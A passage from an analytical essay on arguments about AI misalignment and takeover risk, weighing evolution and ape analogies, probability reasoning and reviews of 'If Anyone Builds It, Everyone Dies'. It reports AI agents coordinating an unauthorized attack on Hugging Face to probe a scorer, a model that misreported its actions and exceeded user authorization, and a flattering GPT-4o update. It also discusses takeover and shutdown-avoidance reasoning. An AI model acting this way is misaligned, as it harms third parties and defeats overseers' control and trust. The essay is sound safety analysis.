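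The agents divided up the work and achieved things that none could have alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assignment, but at least one considered it malicious and refused. The agents didn't need the attack to cheat. They had found a way to produce the right answers within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

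The incident is closer to a single event than to 700 separate decisions, so the share of agents that took part (700 of 1,200, or 58%) is a poor estimate of how likely an agent is to do so. The agents were copies of a few models, and they were reading one another's messages. One agent set up the message board that the others joined, and another gave out hundreds of assignments. If either had acted differently, far fewer agents might have taken part, or none. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse most of the records.

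The agents' motive was unclear at first. The Decoder reported in July that, according to OpenAI, the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to find out what motivated the worst ones and how training produced those motives. Without that work, nobody can tell whether such incidents share a cause.

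Working in teams may contribute to misalignment in AI agents. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### Two models in one week

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version. The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond what users had authorized without asking.

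Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to leave tasks unfinished. An agent that works around every obstacle will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are limits people set on purpose. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the right balance was hard to find, and OpenAI planned to investigate what had made the model worse.

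OpenAI was trying to make a better product when it developed GPT-6.1 Astra, so this case is an incident rather than an experiment. It shows that a new version can be more capable and less trustworthy than the one before. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse in two safety evaluations, but the original report didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

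Six days earlier Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), this model, by contrast, did better than any earlier model on the company's main alignment test, which covers thousands of simulated situations, and was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had also added to its tests impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, both of which earlier tests had neglected. More capable models therefore do not necessarily behave worse.

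Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of Opus 5.5, says that without the released product's safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

That rating relies on a longer document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Part of the argument is that earlier models didn't turn out to have it. The report acknowledges that it could be wrong, because models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give an outside assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*,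 but they worked only from the report, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning but made no measurements of their own.

### A failure after release

Tests can catch a problem in time, as OpenAI's decision about Astra shows, but they don't always. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and agreed with users who needed to hear disagreement. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

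OpenAI's flattering update is a deployed case of something Yudkowsky and Soares warn about, a system that learns to get approval instead of helping. The damage was limited because people noticed the flattery and OpenAI could restore the earlier version. The incident also proves that this failure can happen in the ordinary training of a popular product, which CoinRun could not prove. To estimate how often it happens, we would need to know how many updates used similar rewards without this result.

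### What still has no direct case

The CoinRun experiment shows that training can produce a competent system with the wrong goal, so that claim no longer depends on the example of human evolution. The objection that evolution works differently from gradient descent doesn't apply, because the CoinRun agent was trained by gradient descent. Research on emergent misalignment also shows that teaching a language model one bad habit can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

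The comparison with apes is no longer needed to show that machines can harm people without trying to dominate them. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents in the July incident were trying to pass a test and attacked a company to help them do so, much as people clear forests for timber without meaning to harm the apes. The incident also showed that machines can share what they learn and work together in ways nobody authorized.

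Optimists can likewise rely less on human childhood. The work by Chen and colleagues shows directly that training can improve a model's behaviour in tests it wasn't trained on. But it doesn't show that any model cares about people the way an owner cares about a dog, since a model that imitated caring well enough would get the same score.

There is also no direct example of a sharp left turn. GPT-6.1 Astra became better at finishing tasks and worse at respecting limits, the combination Soares fears, but OpenAI's ordinary tests revealed this before release. Soares expects a much larger and more sudden change, and expects that such tests would then come too late.

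Above all, nobody has built a system far more capable than humans at the things that keep humans in control. The agents in July outnumbered the staff supervising them and went unnoticed for long enough to attack another company. Even so, people could afterwards read the agents' messages, reconstruct much of what had happened and stop training other models while they improved the safeguards. Apes could do nothing comparable about humans. The central question in the second species argument is whether people could still do this with a far more capable system, and no experiment or incident has yet tested it.

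## Where arguments pass from possible to likely

Few people in this debate deny that an AI could end up with the wrong goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accept that it is logically possible that all of today's AIs are hiding malicious motives. They compare this with a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office and might be either generous or trying to poison everyone. One could even claim that most of the possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody takes the poisoning seriously without specific evidence of a plot. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their critics had told them that doing so would destroy the world.

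Barnett and colleagues were answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The book's main chapter on AI motives contains stories and comparisons with evolution but almost no experiments on real networks. Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody can test a theory in time if it predicts only what a future superintelligence will do. They also discuss examples of AI misbehaviour from the book's online supplement, such as blackmail in a test and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They think these cases are better evidence of human-like motives than of alien ones, because people also blackmail and hate one another.

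Collier's review *More Was Possible* (Asterisk, September 2025) makes a different complaint, that the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence." The book argues that AIs will have strange values because developers grow them by training instead of designing them by hand. But Yudkowsky expected strange values in 2006, when he thought programmers would design AIs by hand. If the conclusion stays the same when its premise is reversed, it must depend on something else. Collier thinks it depends on AI becoming superhuman very suddenly, which the book mentions in two sentences and doesn't defend. Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs this.

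Other reviewers had similar doubts. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog found the evolution comparison useful for building intuition, but said it couldn't settle anything unless the book dealt with the differences between evolution and training. Kraus (2025) made the objection in the title of a Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The critics all complain that writers start from a possibility nobody disputes and treat the forecast as almost equally certain, when a forecast needs a known mechanism and measured rates.

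### The premises that a forecast needs

Suppose a training process rewards some result, X. Here are three claims about the minds it produces:

- They may not want X.
- They can never want X.
- They usually won't want X, unless somebody takes special care.

Human evolution proves that minds produced by optimizing for X may not want X. It also disproves the claim that they can never want it, since among eight billion people, someone almost certainly understands inclusive genetic fitness and wants to maximize their own. But a forecast about AI needs something like a claim about what usually happens, and one species can't establish that.

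Even that claim is not enough to predict a disaster. A writer who starts from the human case needs to add that

- the case is typical of what optimizing processes produce;
- it is relevant to the way people train AI;
- the gap between intended and actual goals will be large enough to matter;
- the gap will persist when developers try to correct it;
- people will be unable to recover once it causes harm.

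Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, considers what follows if the human case is typical of every mind that selection or training has changed. Humanity's distant descendants will also have changed unpredictably, so if unpredictable wants lead the powerful to kill the weak, any large group of these descendants will kill any small one. Hanson thinks the argument therefore proves too much. Some people told him that AI would change faster than people do, or that human desires are harder to reshape, but he pointed out that culture reshapes human desires too. A better reply is that human descendants will have human brains, at least for a long time, and AIs won't. But the forecast then depends on the difference between brains and neural networks, and the fact that humans don't pursue fitness adds little to it.

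The objection to relevance is mostly about how evolution and training work. A comment quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* adds that two processes can share causes and still be poor guides to each other, because a shared cause may play a different role in each. For example, heavy rain fills a reservoir but floods a mine, so an engineer who had only worked in mines would know what rain is but misjudge whether a reservoir needs it.

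On the size of the gap, *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by someone with a background in social science and national security, draws the opposite lesson from the book's sucralose example. It treats sucralose as a fix for overeating that brings people closer to what evolution favoured, and adds that nobody fails to have children because they are too busy eating sweetener. The reviewer also complains that analogies "don't tell me where to stop."

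The same reviewer doubts that an AI with many drives would pursue any of them without limit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI will always have at least one preference that more matter and energy would satisfy a little better. The reviewer replies that people have insatiable wants too, but these wants conflict. For instance, the reviewer would happily kill every mosquito in the garden but doesn't spray because the poison would also kill the fireflies. This is a fair account of why powerful creatures often leave weaker ones alone, but it isn't very comforting, because people would be safe from an AI for the same reason only if harming them also damaged something it valued.

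The last two premises, about correction and recovery, are the most disputed. Barnett and colleagues say that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. They expect this to continue, since there are many stages between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answers with the example of a general who gains one soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but testing the general's loyalty while a coup would fail doesn't reliably show what he will do once one would succeed. *Contra Collier on IABIED* similarly argues that people might learn something useful from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but the first AI capable of succeeding would still have to be safe.

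The semi-outsider review questions the assumption that there will be no period in which an AI *might* win. People often start fights too early, and an AI that badly wanted to avoid retraining would have a reason to act before its developers changed it. A failed attempt would at least warn people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 weren't trying to take over, but their attack gave such a warning, and OpenAI paused some training and strengthened its safeguards. This is evidence that people can correct AI systems that are still weak enough to stop. Success at that stage can't rule out the problem of Bensinger's general, which arises at a later one.

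How well someone expects correction to work also depends on how closely they think people will supervise AIs. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that the two sides disagree about whether abilities or good goals generalize further partly because they assume different amounts of AI autonomy. He ends up mostly pessimistic.

### Multiplying probabilities

Suppose someone takes the relevance of the human case for granted and gives each of the other four premises a probability of 0.8. If the premises are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. So a reader can find each premise likely and still think the argument probably fails.

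The premises probably aren't independent, though. If developers had little control over an AI's goals, large gaps, failed corrections and an inability to recover would all become more likely. Suppose there is a 75% chance that developers have little control, in which case each premise has a probability of 0.95, and a 25% chance that they have a good deal of control, in which case each has a probability of 0.35. Each premise still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the probability that all four are true rises to 0.61.

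| Relation between the four premises | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| They are all true together or all false together | 0.80 |
| They share a cause, as in the example | 0.61 |
| They are independent | 0.41 |
| No two of them are ever false together | 0.20 |

The same four judgements are therefore compatible with any overall probability from 20% to 80%. A writer who gives a probability for each premise should also explain how the truth of one would affect the probability of the others.

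Ignoring such connections can lead to large errors. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. At 50% per stage, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown strengths that help in the later ones, and Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster splits an outcome into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and forgets to ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened.

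Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk from misaligned AI in stages. He gave a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training won't align them, a 30% chance that deliberate efforts will then fail too, a 40% chance that no near miss will make people shut the AI down, and an 80% chance that it could kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying these gives 2.6%. He says he made each estimate assuming that the earlier safeguards had failed. This is the right method, but it is hard to imagine those failures fully. If ordinary training had failed, alignment would be harder than he expects. Someone who therefore gave both deliberate efforts and a shutdown only a 40% chance of working would get 7.8%, three times his figure.

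The optimistic story can be split into steps too. Bensinger lists five things that he thinks must all go right if companies race to build superintelligence. Alignment must be easy enough for researchers to solve with AI help, they must have enough time, the careful companies must make no serious mistakes, the careless ones must be competent or somebody must stop them, and whoever controls the result must use it wisely. Giving each of these a probability of 0.8 and multiplying would put the chance of all five at only one in three. Bensinger explicitly declines to argue this way, and says only that it is hard to be more than 90% sure that all five will go right, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. Multiplication makes a story look unlikely when a writer splits it into steps, so it is a poor way to choose between two stories unless the writer treats both alike.

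### Passages where the claim becomes stronger

The change from "possible" to "likely" often happens in a single sentence. In *A central AI alignment problem*, an essay on the sharp left turn, Soares first describes what happened to humans and then says that once AI abilities generalize in a similar way, "it's predictably the case" that alignment will not. The important word is "predictably". He had already used it about humans, who "predictably" didn't begin to eat for the sake of their fitness, but he already knew the result, and one past case can't show that it was predictable.

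Just before the stronger claim, Soares says that he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it", but he gives a reason a few paragraphs later. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so minds tend to converge on good reasoning, and that nothing comparable draws them towards the goals that people want. This reason doesn't depend on apes, but it proves less than he needs. If nothing pulls goals in any direction, a system that starts with good goals might keep them.

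Soares argues that a more capable system will override training that made it accept shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system survives. This is a better reason to expect restrictions to fail than to expect a well-chosen goal to go wrong. He also acknowledges that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee these problems and adjust the training, but he leaves their proposals for later.

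In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker and a much stronger claim about how training shapes what an AI wants, and Hanson quotes both. The weaker claim is that the link between training and behaviour "can get pretty twisted and complex", which the human case supports. The stronger claim is that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained." The human case doesn't support this, because being unable to predict what a mind will want doesn't show that it won't want something good.

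They try to fill this gap by counting. They say that most AIs would not choose a future full of happy, free people, just as most alien species would not choose to have a large prime number of stones in every home, because such a future is one among an enormous number of possibilities. But the number of possibilities doesn't determine how likely each one is. Only one of the ten billion ten-digit telephone numbers is your mother's, yet you nearly always reach her when you call, because you don't dial at random. The two sides disagree about whether training is more like careful dialling or random dialling, and counting the possibilities can't settle that. Barnett and colleagues mock the same mistake with their cookie example.

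Readers of Hanson's review also questioned whether human tastes were unpredictable. Falk Lieder argued that anyone could have expected something like sucralose. A creature with a limited brain has to recognize what helps it by simple signs, such as sweetness for energy, and sooner or later something new will have the sign without the benefit. If such failures are predictable, developers can look for them in AI and guard against them. Erich Grunewald replied that this argument works for sweeteners but hardly for poetry, chess or monasticism. Both are probably right, because developers may be able to predict that an AI's goals will go wrong in new conditions, and even some of the ways they will, without being able to list them all.

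Optimists make the same kind of step. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell starts from the large number of humans alive and says that human success, translated to AI, "corresponds to the positive singularity of our wildest dreams". He gives no reason for the translation. An enormous population might count as success in natural selection, but a good future for people involves much more than population size. He concludes that evolution adapted the brain's protections against misalignment "in tandem" with its new abilities. Such a mechanism would be useful if real, but a population count can't show when the protections evolved, or whether they did anything during the leap in human abilities.

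Turner and Pope are more careful. They mainly recommend studying how people come to care about things, which requires only that the process exists. In criticizing pessimists, Pope warned against judging whether a mechanism will scale before anyone understands it, but this warning applies equally to optimism, including his own. He takes encouragement from the wide variation in human kindness, which is a reason to expect kinder AIs only if developers can recognize kindness in a machine.

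Barnett and colleagues often criticize analogies, but they also use one. They say that someone raised in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, and conclude, "You do get what you train for." The example is reasonable evidence that upbringing shapes people's opinions, but they also say it predicts how people will behave. Medieval Christians learned that lending at interest was a sin, yet Italian banking families such as the Medici grew rich partly by disguising interest as profit on currency exchange. Barnett and colleagues separately argue that AI training should be predictable because gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly, while natural selection could only adjust genes. But in the lending example, they generalize from one human belief to the values of machines in general.

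### Three comparisons from one history

All three comparisons rest on facts about one species. Humans overpowered the other apes, they don't pursue fitness, and they learn to care about one another. Most of these facts come from the same few hundred thousand years, so together they are less evidence than a reader might think.

Suppose someone gives a claim about AI a probability of 20%, or odds of one to four, and then hears three pieces of evidence, each of which would double the odds on its own. If the three are independent, the odds should rise to eight to four, or 67%. If they all describe the same event, the odds should rise only to two to four, or 33%. If they partly overlap, the right figure is somewhere in between, and counting the pieces of evidence isn't enough to find it.

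The comparison with apes is mainly about power, and the one with evolution is mainly about goals. A pessimist needs both, and both could easily fail for the same reason. If Henrich is right about cumulative culture, humans overpowered other apes largely because they could build on what earlier generations knew. Culture also created the contraceptives and careers that now separate human desires from fitness, and it led some people to care about strangers. An AI that acquired and used culture differently from humans might therefore differ from them in all these respects.

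The overlap is just as much of a problem for optimists. Someone who thinks human kindness is a lucky result of life in small groups of apes can't treat that kindness as independent confirmation that AI will be kind. Someone who thinks humans are too peculiar to show that AIs will be dangerous should also hesitate to use them as proof that AIs will be safe.

### What the comparisons' defenders reply

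Bensinger denies that the book infers from one failure of evolution that AI developers will fail too. He says evolution *illustrates* how complicated the connection can be between what training rewards and what the resulting mind wants, and is also how researchers first noticed the problem. He then argues, without relying on evolution, that optimizing for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that balance one another in training. He says today's AIs show signs of such a mixture, and that when companies correct bad behaviour, they mostly hide the symptoms, so a restriction may hold in English but fail when users switch to Portuguese.

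A comparison is only an illustration if the conclusion would hardly change were the comparison wrong. Bensinger is therefore right that evolution only illustrates his forecast if the forecast would hardly change after biologists discovered that most people do want to maximize their fitness. If it would change a lot, evolution was serving as evidence and must meet the usual standards for evidence. His version without evolution has the advantage that researchers can test much of it. The automated researchers of August 2026 found corrections that carried over to new tests and larger models, which counts against the claim that fixes only hide symptoms, at least for failures that people can already measure.

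People who replied to Barnett and colleagues also objected to their demand for experimental evidence. One commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour might not appear until AIs are very capable, and that when researchers produce an early version of it, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Soares had already addressed the charge that his view can't be tested. He said in advance that a language model's ability to answer moral questions well would be little evidence either way, and admitted that people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late. He called this property of his view "inconvenient", but it doesn't make the view false. If a safe AI and a dangerous one would both answer well, good answers don't change the odds that an AI is dangerous. They can't support Soares's view either, so he needs some other source for his confidence.

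Another reply is that the burden of proof lies with whoever says AI is safe. When MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, asked how anyone could be so sure that current work on alignment would be insufficient, a commenter asked how anyone could be sure it would be sufficient. This is a strong reply when the decision is about what to permit. A regulator can refuse to approve a new drug without believing that it kills people, because the manufacturer has to show that it is safe. Inspectors also check the kitchens of a company that feeds a million people, even if they don't suspect anyone there of poisoning the cookies.

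But the burden of proof determines who has to produce evidence before acting, and it doesn't make a disaster more likely. "You haven't shown that this is safe" is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't support the claim that "everyone dies". Yudkowsky and Soares make both claims, and the reply defends only the call for caution.

Defenders can also argue that a risk doesn't have to be likely to justify action. Bensinger compares the situation to putting your family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Nobody would do it unless every alternative was terrible, and they wouldn't need proof that a crash was more likely than not before refusing. Bentham's Bulldog, an optimist by the standards of this debate, thinks even the 2.6% risk he estimates is outrageous to take with everyone's lives.

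Soares thinks there is a very large chance that AI will kill everyone, and he "thoroughly" disclaims the version of this argument that says people should work on the problem even if the chance is tiny. He has good reason to reject it. If any conceivable catastrophe justified action, however unlikely it was, people would have to act against countless catastrophes, some of which would call for opposite measures. The argument from high stakes therefore still needs a probability, though a rough one well below 50% may be enough.

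### How much the conclusion needs to claim

The dispute between MacAskill and Bensinger shows how much depends on which conclusion people are defending. In a critical review of the book, MacAskill called its proposed ban extremely unlikely to happen and possibly harmful. If the leading companies stopped, for instance, others could catch up, and more companies might be racing if development later resumed. Bensinger took him to mean, roughly, that governments should sit back while companies built superintelligence.

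MacAskill replied that he did not believe this. He described the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, somewhere between 1% and 40%, and had elsewhere put his own estimate at 1 to 10%. He wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI down, and people to try many technical and political measures at once. He objected to the claim that none of these measures could make a meaningful difference without a worldwide halt, and thought the claim could also do harm. He had recently failed to persuade someone who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety, because that person equated "AI safety" with stopping AI and considered that hopeless.

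They also disagreed about facts that have little to do with the human comparisons. MacAskill's best guess was that when AI takes over AI research, it will make three to five years of progress in one. He put the chance of a much larger acceleration at 10 to 20%, and thought this might explain much of why other researchers were more worried than he was. Bensinger didn't think gradual progress would help much, and compared it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

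Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, took part in the discussion and had a mixed opinion of the book. He thought it did an excellent job of explaining what evolution suggests about AI goals, and he recommended it to general readers. But he noticed that it has two versions of its thesis. The cautious version, which he had a good deal of sympathy for, is that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with techniques like today's, in a world like today's. The version on the cover is that everyone dies if anyone builds it at all.

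To get from the cautious version to the claim in their book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that nothing that happens before anyone builds a superintelligence will matter. Shlegeris thinks people may have powerful AIs to help them for some time before then, and that researchers will have had much more practice with systems that do harmful things nobody intended. He expects this period to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and thinks the book hardly discusses it. Evolution can't show that these opportunities won't matter, because nothing in human history corresponds to a designer who watches early versions fail and changes the next one.

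Shlegeris would readily support a weaker claim, that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, that none of the reasons for hope is certain, and that developers should have to show that the probability of extinction is extremely low, which they are not on course to do. In a conversation with Shlegeris about MacAskill's review, Bensinger said that MacAskill seemed to share most of the views MIRI cares about most, such as that a slowdown would be good in principle and that the companies are wildly irresponsible. He said these views mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50% or much worse. Shlegeris replied that the book had chosen to emphasize a much stronger claim, so it was reasonable for MacAskill to respond to that one. Shlegeris is right about the book, but if Bensinger is right about what matters, the policies he most wants don't require anyone to believe that AI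 will almost certainly kill everyone, and a comparison with one species only has to support a much weaker claim.
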